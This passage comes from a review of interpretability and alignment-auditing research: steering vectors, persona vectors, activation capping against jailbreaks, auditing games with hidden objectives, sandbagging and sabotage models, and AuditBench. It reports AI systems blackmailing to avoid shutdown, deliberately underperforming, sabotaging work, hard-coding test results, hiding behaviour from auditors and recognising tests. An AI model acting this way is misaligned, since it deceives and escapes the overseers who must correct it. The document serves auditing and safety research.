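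Mini and colleagues describe the network as having goal representations that can be retargeted. Their results also fit a more modest description, in which the edits change what the network perceives in the maze but not its goals. A mouse that still seeks cheese will go to the wrong square if the network's activations represent the cheese as being there. In fact, Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as stopping the network from perceiving the cheese. The edits can steer the mouse under either description, but changing what an agent perceives would be a poor way to align one that could later notice the mistake.

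### Character traits in language models

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) applies the same kind of edit to the personalities of language models. It describes an automatic method, tested on two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The user supplies the name and description of a trait. The system writes prompts that bring out the trait and its opposite, then takes the difference between the average activations for the two, as above. The main experiments used evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and a tendency to make up facts. Adding the vector for evil made the models talk about unethical acts, and adding the one for sycophancy made them flatter the user. The vectors were also active before the model began its response, so they could be used to predict which traits the response would show.

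The more important experiments dealt with traits that models acquire by accident. Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in many unrelated ways, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In Anthropic's experiments, even training on wrong answers to maths problems made models more evil, more sycophantic and more inclined to invent facts.

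Subtracting the vectors after such training reversed these changes, but it also lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a general test of knowledge. The researchers then tried adding the vectors during training and removing them afterwards, which they compare to giving a vaccine. While a vector is present, it supplies the shift in personality that would help the model fit the bad data, so training builds less of that shift into the weights. Once the vectors were removed, the models behaved much better than they would have otherwise, with little or no loss on MMLU. The method also doesn't reward a model for fooling a detector, because the model still learns only from the original data.

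Developers can also use the vectors to choose training data. The researchers measured how strongly training examples activated each vector, and found that training on the highest-scoring examples from a large collection of real conversations produced more of the trait. Some of these examples looked harmless to people and to a language model that screened them. For instance, requests for romantic role-play activated the vector for sycophancy.

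In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used an SAE to look for the source of emergent misalignment, comparing GPT-4o's activations before and after harmful training. They found several features that had become more active and called the most influential one a "toxic persona". Steering the original model towards this feature produced misaligned answers, and steering the misaligned models away from it made such answers less common. Training a misaligned model further on a few hundred harmless examples also restored good behaviour, without steering.

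Other work treats personality as a space with several dimensions. Researchers have made pairs of vectors for each of the "Big Five" traits from psychology, such as extraversion. These vectors can be combined by simple arithmetic, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *Persona Cartography* (2026) uses the same five traits but changes the model's weights, by training small add-on modules that each strengthen or weaken one trait.

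### The assistant axis

In 2026 Anthropic described a study of how the assistant, the character that developers train a language model to play, differs from other characters the model can play. The researchers had three open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, play 275 characters, including an editor, a jester and a ghost, and recorded the average activations for each. In all three models, the direction along which the characters' activations varied most ran from roles such as consultant and analyst to roles such as ghost and hermit. This direction closely matched the difference between the assistant's activations and the average of the other characters' activations. The researchers call that difference the assistant axis. Versions of the models that had not yet been trained as assistants had a very similar axis.

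Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to take on other identities. Some invented a human past and years of professional experience. When the steering was strong, they tended to write in a mystical, theatrical style regardless of the prompt. Steering towards the assistant end made them more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The jailbreaks in this case asked the model to play a character willing to help with something harmful.

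Constant steering might reduce a model's abilities, so the researchers developed a gentler edit called activation capping, which acts only when the model drifts too far from its usual character. If a is the axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest value along it that counts as normal for the assistant, we can write the edit as

h′ = h + max(0, τ − h·a) a

If τ is 5, an activation that measures 7 along the axis stays the same, and one that measures 2 moves up to 5. Capping cut the rate of harmful responses to jailbreaks by roughly half, and the models did as well as before on tests of ability.

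Models also drifted from the assistant persona without any jailbreak. In simulated conversations, they stayed close to it when the subject was programming, but drifted when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed the model about its own nature. In one of these conversations, Llama 3.3 70B came to act as a distressed user's romantic partner and then encouraged thoughts of suicide, but it didn't do this with capping.

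Capping left half of the harmful responses to jailbreaks in place, so it is a useful extra protection but not a guarantee. It also keeps the model in character as the assistant, which is safe only to the extent that the assistant's own goals are safe.

### Steering compared with simpler methods

Adding a vector is not usually the best way to change what a model writes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods of getting two of Google's Gemma 2 models to bring a chosen concept into their answers. Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAE features were not competitive for steering or for detecting a concept. Simple methods, such as subtracting average activations, were best for detection.

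A developer who only wants different answers should therefore try a prompt first. But the comparison doesn't measure steering's other uses. Steering can show whether a model uses a given representation, which a prompt can't, and auditors can apply it to a model that might not follow instructions honestly. The vaccine method is also different because it changes what a model learns.

A label that describes a feature well may poorly predict the effect of steering with that feature. In a preliminary note published by Anthropic's interpretability team in May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner examined two features that both seemed to represent the colour green. Both were active when a model read a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing the first changed the answer from "green" to "red", but suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature fed into later features for the numerical colour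 codes used in web design. When the researchers asked the model for the code for green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

The researchers tested whether knowing a feature's later connections makes it easier to predict its effect. They made ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to change the answer. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing gives 0.5.

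| Information about each feature | Average rank of the right feature |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| The same text, and the words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| The same text, and its later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were barely better than guessing, and the later connections helped only modestly. With so few groups, the exact figures don't mean much. But the problem matters for safety, as the researchers showed with several features related to desperation. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally refuses to blackmail anyone in Anthropic's blackmail test. Strengthening one of the features made it do so, but strengthening the others did not. The researchers think the effective feature is connected to acting on desperation, and the others to describing it. An overseer who had suppressed one of the others might have wrongly believed the danger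 was gone.

### Outputs, traits and objectives

It takes stronger evidence to show that one of these edits changed a trait than to show that it changed an output, and stronger evidence still to show that it replaced an objective. Any of these edits can look like control over what a model is trying to do.

Researchers can show that an edit changes outputs by trying it on some prompts and comparing the answers, and the experiments above clearly show this. To show that an edit changes a trait, they have to find the new behaviour across many situations, including some unlike those used to build the vector. The evidence that edits can change traits is fairly good, at least in small and medium-sized open models. Capping worked on jailbreaks in 44 categories of harm, and the vaccine method left models better behaved even after researchers removed the vector. It is less clear how long such changes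 would last under further training.

Replacing an objective is much more demanding. The model would have to use all its abilities to pursue the new target, even in untested situations, and no part of it could continue to pursue the old one. The maze network comes closest, because the mouse used its navigation skill to reach squares the researchers had picked. But the mouse still tended to head for the top-right corner, and the network still had undiscovered ways of tracking cheese. The experiments on language models didn't attempt to replace an objective. Haiku's blackmail, for example, served the aim of avoiding shutdown, which the scenario had suggested. The edit made the model willing to act on that aim but didn't give it a new one.

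The difference matters most for a deceptively aligned model. Researchers build a vector for evil from openly evil responses, which a deceptive model would avoid giving until it was safe to do so. Subtracting the vector might make the model more pleasant without affecting its plans. Its developers could then see an improvement on every test of character while the objective they were worried about remained.

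## How do auditing games measure progress, and what have they found?

To test whether a method finds hidden objectives, researchers need some models whose objectives are already known. The auditing games that Colognese proposed in 2022 provide them, because one team builds each model and knows what the other team has to find. Several groups have since played versions of these games with large language models.

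### A red team, a blue team and a judge

A game starts with an interpretability team, the blue team, claiming that its method can do something specific, such as tell whether a network is optimising. It then proceeds in rounds:

1. A red team designs a pass-or-fail test, usually by training some models that have the property and some that don't.
2. The blue team applies its method to the models.
3. A judge checks that the blue team passed by using its method, and not by exploiting some feature of the experiment.
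4. If the blue team passes, the red team designs a harder test.

If there were no judge, the blue team could pass many tests without using its method. For example, if one model plays chess well and another makes random legal moves, anyone can tell them apart by watching them play.

Colognese described four games:

- *Detecting optimisation.* The blue team has to say which of the two chess models is optimising. A harder version adds a model that looks only a move or two ahead, which Colognese counted as not yet optimising.
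- *Detecting objectives.* The red team trains several maze agents to reach different objects, and the blue team has to match each agent to its object. A variant tests time horizons, with one agent that always collects objects and another that stops after a set time and then acts randomly.
- *Retargeting objectives.* The red team trains an agent to reach one object and then names another. The blue team has to edit the agent so that it goes to the second object.
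- *Editing the world model.* The red team picks a fact for the blue team to change, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, and prepares questions that depend on it, such as how to get there from London.

Colognese preferred this design to a fixed benchmark and to open-ended exploration. He thought both were useful, but researchers who rely on them may end up with methods that suit only the models they studied. A red team that answers every success with a harder test encourages methods that work in the worst case, and so might work on future models. But results are hard to compare when the test keeps changing.

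### The circle in the design

Colognese also identified a circular problem in his own design. To test a detector for some property, the red team needs some models that it knows have the property and others that it knows lack it. But knowing this seems to require a working detector, which is what the game is supposed to test.

The red team could instead infer the property from behaviour. Colognese suggested that a network that wins at chess is probably doing some form of optimisation. Absence is harder to establish, because a network that plays random legal moves doesn't need to optimise but might still do so internally. The red team could also train a model to imitate one that has the property. But someone would first have to establish that the original has it, and the copy might produce the same moves in a different way.

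A model's behaviour is little help in confirming that it is deceptively aligned, so later games have mostly planted narrower properties that the red team can verify by observing behaviour.

### A model that exploits its reward model

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the first large auditing game on a language model. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers roughly as human raters would but makes systematic errors. The red team trained a language model to have the hidden objective of exploiting those errors.

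Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later audited a version of this model based on Claude Haiku 3.5, describe two stages of training. The model first learned from synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, but others were not, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. The model then learned to act on 47 of them and to conceal this. Marks and colleagues tested it on the other five, and it acted on those too, which suggests that it was applying what it had learned about reward models and not just repeating the 47 habits.

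Four teams who knew nothing about this training then investigated the model, and three of them found its objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data. They used SAEs, searches of the data, and unusual prompts, such as having the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

This comparison doesn't show how much access to the model's internals contributed, because the fourth team lacked the training data as well as the weights. The data included documents that described the biases outright. Auditors can't expect to find such documents when an objective arose by accident.

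### Automated auditors

A human team can play a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Teams also vary in skill, and there are too few experts for good statistics. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes language-model agents that can play the same game many times from the same starting point, so researchers can measure how much a tool improves the success rate.

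One agent investigated the model by chatting with it, searching its training data and using interpretability tools. It found the hidden objective in 13% of runs, and often fixated on its early hypotheses. When researchers ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The interpretability tools and the data search were both key to finding the objective.

A second agent wrote tests for behaviours that researchers named, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. A third held hundreds of conversations in parallel and discovered seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person still had to review many transcripts. One commenter worried that the agents had missed some of the more dangerous behaviours, including hard-coding answers to test cases. Anthropic warned that the first agent might do worse elsewhere,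 because it had developed and evaluated the agent on the same game.

### Finding the cause without the training data

The SAE in those audits was trained on the same data as the model, including the documents about the invented study. When the researchers gave agents an SAE trained without those documents, the agents failed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worried that the SAE was mainly a complicated way to search for incriminating text.

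In 2026 the researchers repeated the game with a new agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They trained an SAE and a natural language autoencoder (NLA) on generic text only. To win, the agent had to establish that the model knew its habits exploited documented errors in reward models. Agents with an NLA and ordinary chat could win without access to the training data. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and found NLA explanations that referred to known reward-model biases. The SAE didn't reliably help. It had features for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

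The NLA started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had implicit knowledge of the documents even though its own training didn't include them. It would have the same advantage in a real audit. The choice of layer is a more serious concern, because auditors of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know in advance which layer to read. The researchers read activations just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. An NLA trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models.

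The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of biases that agents found. It mainly helped them work out what the biases had in common. It didn't help agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the documents about the study. These agents usually searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they looked mainly in the later stages, where they expected to find the cause.

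### Sandbaggers and saboteurs

Marks and colleagues' game had only one model, and the teams knew that something was wrong with it. Real auditors also have to avoid flagging harmless models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging models without raising false alarms about others. Sandbagging is hiding a capability, for example by deliberately doing badly on a test for dangerous skills.

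To avoid this circularity, the red team trained two models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. To qualify as a sandbagger, a model had to score at least ten percentage points higher on some task when given the password, which proved that it had the ability. The red team also built three benign models, two with odd habits that might look suspicious. The blue team had 160 person-hours to investigate all five models without training them, then another 80 in which it could train them. The table gives the blue team's estimates of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

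| Model | What the red team built | Estimate without training | Estimate with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger that imitates a much smaller model on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger that underperforms only on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign model that overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign model that sometimes switches languages | 91% | 49% |
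| Yew | Benign small model with extra layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

An estimate counted as correct if it was at least 90% for a sandbagger or at most 50% for a benign model. The blue team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it was confident that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy.

The blue team had relied mostly on transcripts and prompts. Its deception probes would have led to somewhat better predictions, but the team didn't trust them enough to use them much. The probes gave false alarms on double negatives, as the red team had expected, and the blue team had no good way to check them. The probes also faced an easier test than they could have, because the rules barred the red team from training its models to evade tools that read activations.

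Training was more effective. Training on a single correct example from a task restored a sandbagger's full performance on that task. The training sometimes improved benign models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Developers could therefore use it to remove sandbagging even if they couldn't detect it. But it may work less well on a model that underperforms in pursuit of some goal than on one that responds to a password.

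In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), the auditor did much better against easier opponents. The researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, but not to hide this from auditors. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of conversations with the saboteurs and two benign models. A researcher reviewed the agent's results and classified all five models correctly within two hours.

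The agent's own reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but it left this evidence out when it summarised thousands of transcripts. Three saboteurs is also a small sample. If every detection rate was equally likely beforehand, catching all three still leaves a one-in-five chance of missing the next, even if it is just as careless.

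### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) turned the auditing game into a benchmark, *AuditBench*. They gave copies of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or synthetic documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train the models not to confess. The weaker method showed a model only good responses, while the stronger one also showed it confessions to avoid. The combinations produced 56 models.

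Sheshadri and colleagues report that training against confession greatly reduced how often models confessed. Models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts before this training and about 2% after the stronger version of it. For models trained on conversations, the rate fell from about 9% to about 1%.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for 896 runs per set. One set only let it chat with the model, and the other 12 each added one tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour.

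| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the start of the reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools reads the model's activations. In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering as an assistant, so it may reveal things it learned to hide in that role. The helper model writes many varied prompts for a technique, runs them all and returns the results.

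White-box tools, which use the model's internals, were most useful on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confession. The average success rate on these models was 46.9% with a white-box tool and 40.2% with chat alone. The tools made almost no difference on the corresponding models trained on conversations. On models with the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered the success rate by an average of almost four percentage points. Activation oracles were among the best white-box tools, while SAEs and the logit lens helped little.

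Averages hide some large differences between behaviours. One of the easier models expressed scepticism about regulating AI when users discussed specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with an SAE and 14 with an activation oracle. The SAE showed features for AI governance, which led the agent to ask about policy. But the agent also succeeded in 15 runs using text completion with a helper, so white-box access wasn't necessary even here.

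None of the white-box tools helped with another behaviour, in which the model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. When the helper had the model write messages as a user, the model wrote as people who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then made the same claim and noticed the difference in the model's responses.

Most of these models were easier to audit than a competent deceiver would be. On the hardest group, trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. That result matters most to an overseer who wants a guarantee, though nobody knows which group most resembles future models.

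### A tool alone and a tool in use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested tools without an agent by asking a language model that knew the hidden behaviour whether a tool's output contained evidence of it. They found that some tools passed this test but didn't help the agent. They call this difference the tool-to-agent gap and found three causes for it.

Agents often underused tools or used them badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, they never tried it. When they could choose the first words of a reply, they often chose words the model would probably have written anyway.

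Some tools also distracted agents from questions that would have worked. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to misalignment they didn't have, and agents followed these false leads. Agents that read another auditor's transcripts questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of the agents with transcripts used those questions to pursue suspicions from the transcripts.

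The third cause is that recognising evidence for a known answer is much easier than thinking of the answer. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the test results. SAE features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, which seems an obvious clue to anyone who knows the secret, but agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code.

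A better agent might close part of this gap, so the benchmark measures the agent as well as the tools. An inspector looking for an unknown objective will still face the third problem, however good the tool is. Published examples of successful interpretability can be misleading because readers, unlike that inspector, usually know what the tool was supposed to find.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

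Researchers usually make test models by fine-tuning (further training) an existing model, often on data about little besides the behaviour they want to plant. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that such narrow data can make the behaviour unrealistically easy to find.

They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text. At each of the first five token positions j, they computed the average difference between the models' activations in the middle layer:

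δⱼ = average of (h_fine-tuned,ⱼ − h_original,ⱼ)

The differences revealed the planted behaviour even though the texts had nothing to do with it. Translating δⱼ into words gave terms like "culinary" for a model that had learned false facts about baking. When the researchers added the difference to the activations of a model trained to love cats and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about coffee for cats.

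An agent with this information identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models when it could ask five questions, and for 82% when it could ask none. An agent that could only chat with the models identified the subject for 39%, even with fifty questions.

Minder and colleagues suggest that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by always treating words about baking as more likely. In support of this, removing the shift made the models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. Two of the three models tested this way also became better at predicting ordinary text. The kind of broad training that turns a model into an assistant left few or no traces.

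A natural objective, formed during long and varied training, might therefore be much harder to find than a planted one. The finding doesn't account for every success in an auditing game, because the method needs the original model for comparison. The white-box tools in AuditBench didn't use that comparison, though their results were modest.

### More realistic test models

Minder and colleagues recommended mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. In their experiments, even one unrelated example for every ten relevant ones substantially weakened the traces of fine-tuning. With equal amounts of each, their agents could no longer reliably identify the subject of the fine-tuning. But some models then learned the false facts less well, and a weakly planted behaviour is harder to find even if the model is no more realistic.

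In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this. They trained 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then compared seven training methods. Adding unrelated data no longer had a consistent effect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the quirk harder to find in two and easier in two, and it made little difference in four.

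Two other approaches were more effective. One built the quirk into the data for an ordinary stage of the model's training, instead of adding it afterwards. The other was distillation, in which a different model learns the quirk by imitating the outputs of a teacher model that already has it. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in directly trained models, but only 16.3% of the time in the imitators. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that a directly trained model picks up some of its training data's unnatural style, while an imitator is trained only on text in the teacher's normal style.

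No ranking of training methods held for every quirk, tool and base model. The researchers therefore recommend testing each tool on models made in many different ways. Their models had only about a billion parameters, too few for sophisticated deception, so the size of these effects in larger models is uncertain.

Unrealistic training can also make tools look worse than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 19 of these models and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general abilities. A model damaged by its training might be a poor test even if it shows the planted behaviour reliably. They suggest checking its general knowledge, conversation and activations against the original, and moving its weights part of the way back:

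W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_trained

At q = 1, the model keeps the planted behaviour at full strength, and at q = 0 it is the original model. Researchers can look for a value in between that preserves both the behaviour and the model's other abilities.

But a test model that resembles its original in every other way isn't necessarily like a model whose flaw arose naturally. The most direct check is to try the same tools on behaviour that nobody planted. Karvonen and colleagues did this in their experiment on edits to prompts, and found that activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs didn't improve agents' predictions. They had chosen those tools because each had helped in earlier auditing games, so the result is a reason for caution about the games. It doesn't prove that planted flaws caused the difference, because the agents also had a different task.

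### Networks with known algorithms

Researchers can avoid Colognese's circle by building a network whose algorithm they already know. His thermostat and the adding network of Geiger and colleagues are small examples. Tracr, a program from Google DeepMind, produces larger ones by converting a short algorithm into the weights of a transformer. Because researchers know what each part of such a network computes, they can check every step of an explanation instead of only its conclusion.

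These networks are much simpler than trained ones, so a method that works on them could still fail on a language model, where concepts overlap and several mechanisms may do the same job. This approach can test detectors for search or simple goals, but not yet for deceptive alignment, because nobody can write out the algorithm of a general-purpose assistant with a secret objective.

A compromise is to train a language model to follow a rule that the researchers chose. In the Pando collection, small models use a hidden decision tree to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a particular car. An agent sees some of a model's answers and the output of an interpretability tool, then has to predict the model's answers to new questions. The researchers know the rule exactly, but not how the network carries it out. Méloux and colleagues found that even a tiny network can have many incompatible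 explanations.

Wang and colleagues found that many of the Pando models had become worse at holding a conversation, and that their written reasoning was easy to distinguish from the original model's. They retrained 80 of the models on the same rules with a method that compares better and worse answers, which largely repaired the damage. The logit lens became more useful mainly on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. A tool's score can therefore depend on how researchers trained the model, even when they know the correct answer exactly.

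## Can high-level research do without an account of the circuits?

An auditor can find a model's hidden behaviour without learning how the network produces it, and the most successful tools in AuditBench don't explain any mechanism. Researchers disagree about whether alignment can rely on such results. Some want to start from a model's objectives and beliefs, and study smaller parts only when a question requires it. Others doubt that anyone can trust a description of a model's objective without tracing the circuits that implement it.

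### Arguments for the top and the bottom

Alignment proposals concern objectives and beliefs, so starting with those is more direct than starting with circuits. Circuit analysis is also slow. Lin and colleagues' detailed account of Leela was mostly about one move in one position, and a language model does far more than choose chess moves.

Findings about objectives may also still apply when architectures change, because any agent that compares plans needs some way to score their outcomes. A catalogue of attention heads, by contrast, is useless for a model that has none. So far this advantage is mostly hypothetical, because researchers have to retrain even a simple probe that detects cheese for each new network.

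The main argument for starting with circuits is that a high-level label can fit everything researchers have observed and still be wrong. For example, developers use a kind of training called unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. If the model then does badly on a test of that knowledge, they may conclude that the knowledge is gone. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the neurons of such models with those of the originals. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, through something like a backdoor. Someone might be able to recover the hidden knowledge, even though the model can get the same test score as one from which the knowledge was removed.

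A complete account of a network would also help with every alignment proposal. The forum post *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* lists several things it might make possible, including retargeting the search and a guarantee that a model honestly reports its beliefs. Its author can't see what less ambitious research offers instead. This is a serious objection, because most proposals depend on showing that a network contains nothing of a certain kind, and a collection of partial findings can't show that.

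### Sparse autoencoders on practical tasks

For several years, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were the main hope for working from the bottom up. If an SAE could rewrite any activation as a few recognisable features, researchers could trace circuits between those features instead of between neurons.

Bushnaq (2024) warned in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that the rewriting lost a great deal. He estimated that when researchers replaced one layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction, the model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He thought many people outside interpretability research didn't realise this, partly because almost all papers on SAEs reported the effect on prediction loss on a linear scale, where an increase from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as one from 4.5 to 5.0 but is much worse. Tracing a circuit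 requires SAEs at several layers at once, which could make the damage worse.

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts that differed from those in training. The team had expected a classifier built on a few interpretable features to work better on these prompts, but ordinary linear probes did better and needed little compute. The team then cut back its research on SAEs.

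In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have an advantage where concepts are hard to detect. SAEs sometimes did better than simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods didn't consistently improve the results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising early results repeatedly misled the researchers, then disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong simple method for comparison.

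SAEs may also fail to find the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested four types of SAE on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of them explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features. This could happen if, for example, two true features point along (1, 0) and (0, 1) and nearly always occur together at similar strengths. An SAE that learned only the direction (1, 1) would reconstruct most activations well without finding either feature.

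SAEs are more useful when researchers don't know what they are looking for. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his Google DeepMind team's work, Nanda says SAEs are good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses but work less well than probes and steering vectors when the concept is already known. Researchers have used SAEs to discover that language models represent whether they know facts about a particular person or thing. But SAEs helped little in AuditBench, even though the agent there had to work out what was hidden. These results all concern one tool for taking networks apart, so they don't show that the mechanisms themselves are unreadable.

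### Google DeepMind's proxy tasks

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up the goal of complete reverse-engineering in favour of what it calls pragmatic interpretability. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that the team had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations from a given number of features, but had no way to tell what a smaller error would let anyone do. The team now judges research by proxy tasks, which are measurable on today's models and stand in for goals involving future ones.

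They choose a proxy task in three steps:

1. They start with a way in which research could help advanced AI go well. For example, developers will need to evaluate how well aligned future models are.
2. They pick a more specific goal, which they call a North Star. In this example, it is to stop models from acting differently when tested.
3. They find a version of the problem in a current model. Here, the proxy task is to take a model that behaves differently because it recognises tests, and suppress that behaviour.

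In their view, a proxy task is good only if succeeding at it would make researchers believe they had made progress towards the North Star.

Their main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but largely because the model recognised the tests and deliberately chose the most ethical action. The researchers built a steering vector from a pair of prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user. When they subtracted this vector from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. SAE features did no better than this simple vector. The researchers had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside Sonnet, but they could still repair the evaluation.

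The 8% figure is hard to interpret, because a vector that merely made the model less careful could also have increased bad behaviour. Nanda and colleagues describe ruling out such side effects as a central difficulty of the task. They also warn that researchers can succeed at a proxy task without getting closer to the real goal. For example, a lie detector might do very well on a benchmark by catching only models that write "I should lie now".

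*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the proposal, objects that it doesn't explain how a researcher would notice that a proxy task had stopped tracking its goal. Nanda and colleagues recommend that researchers regularly try to find flaws in their own proxies, but the review asks who should do this, when, and how. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving a measurement, and that the pragmatic approach confuses the two.

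In response to a similar worry, Nanda and colleagues argue that understanding can itself be the task. Researchers who think they know why a model behaved deceptively can test their explanation by predicting the smallest change to the prompt that would stop the behavior, then making that change. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues ran a similar test, and interpretability tools didn't help.

Pragmatic and high-level research overlap, since both start from what people need to know or change about a model. But steering Sonnet away from recognising tests didn't reveal its objective, and the method doesn't have to work on every possible model, whereas Colognese wanted one that would. A team could therefore do useful pragmatic work for years without establishing any model's objective.

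The team also gives technical reasons for no longer expecting nearly complete reverse-engineering soon. Features can be spread across several layers. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts compensate, which makes it hard to measure what the disabled part did. Modern models also use tools and act over many turns, so explaining one step of computation leaves much of their behaviour unexplained. Nanda and colleagues don't rule out success, and they recommend continuing ambitious reverse-engineering alongside other approaches.

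### Anthropic's change of priorities

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change. It had mainly pursued a long-term plan to explain networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and working out how these interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It is also studying models' cognition at different levels of abstraction.

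Models' written reasoning may become less informative, in which case an overseer who reads only what a model writes would miss more of its thinking. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Another reason for high-level research is a series of incidents in which AI systems launched cyberattacks on real people and systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its situation led to the decision. These are high-level questions, and a developer may need answers before its next release.

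Lindsey also reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating activations into text has been easier. Only this reason bears on whether a full explanation is possible. The other reasons, less informative reasoning and real incidents, would justify moving researchers to urgent work even if circuit analysis were going well.

### Neurons reconsidered

The case for low-level research became stronger in the same period. Researchers had turned to SAEs because single neurons seemed too confusing to study, but several groups now think that judgement was mistaken.

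*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata published by the interpretability company Goodfire, re-examines InceptionV1, the image network that provided much of the early evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were interpretable. When Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its architecture, at the same size and on the same data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were interpretable.

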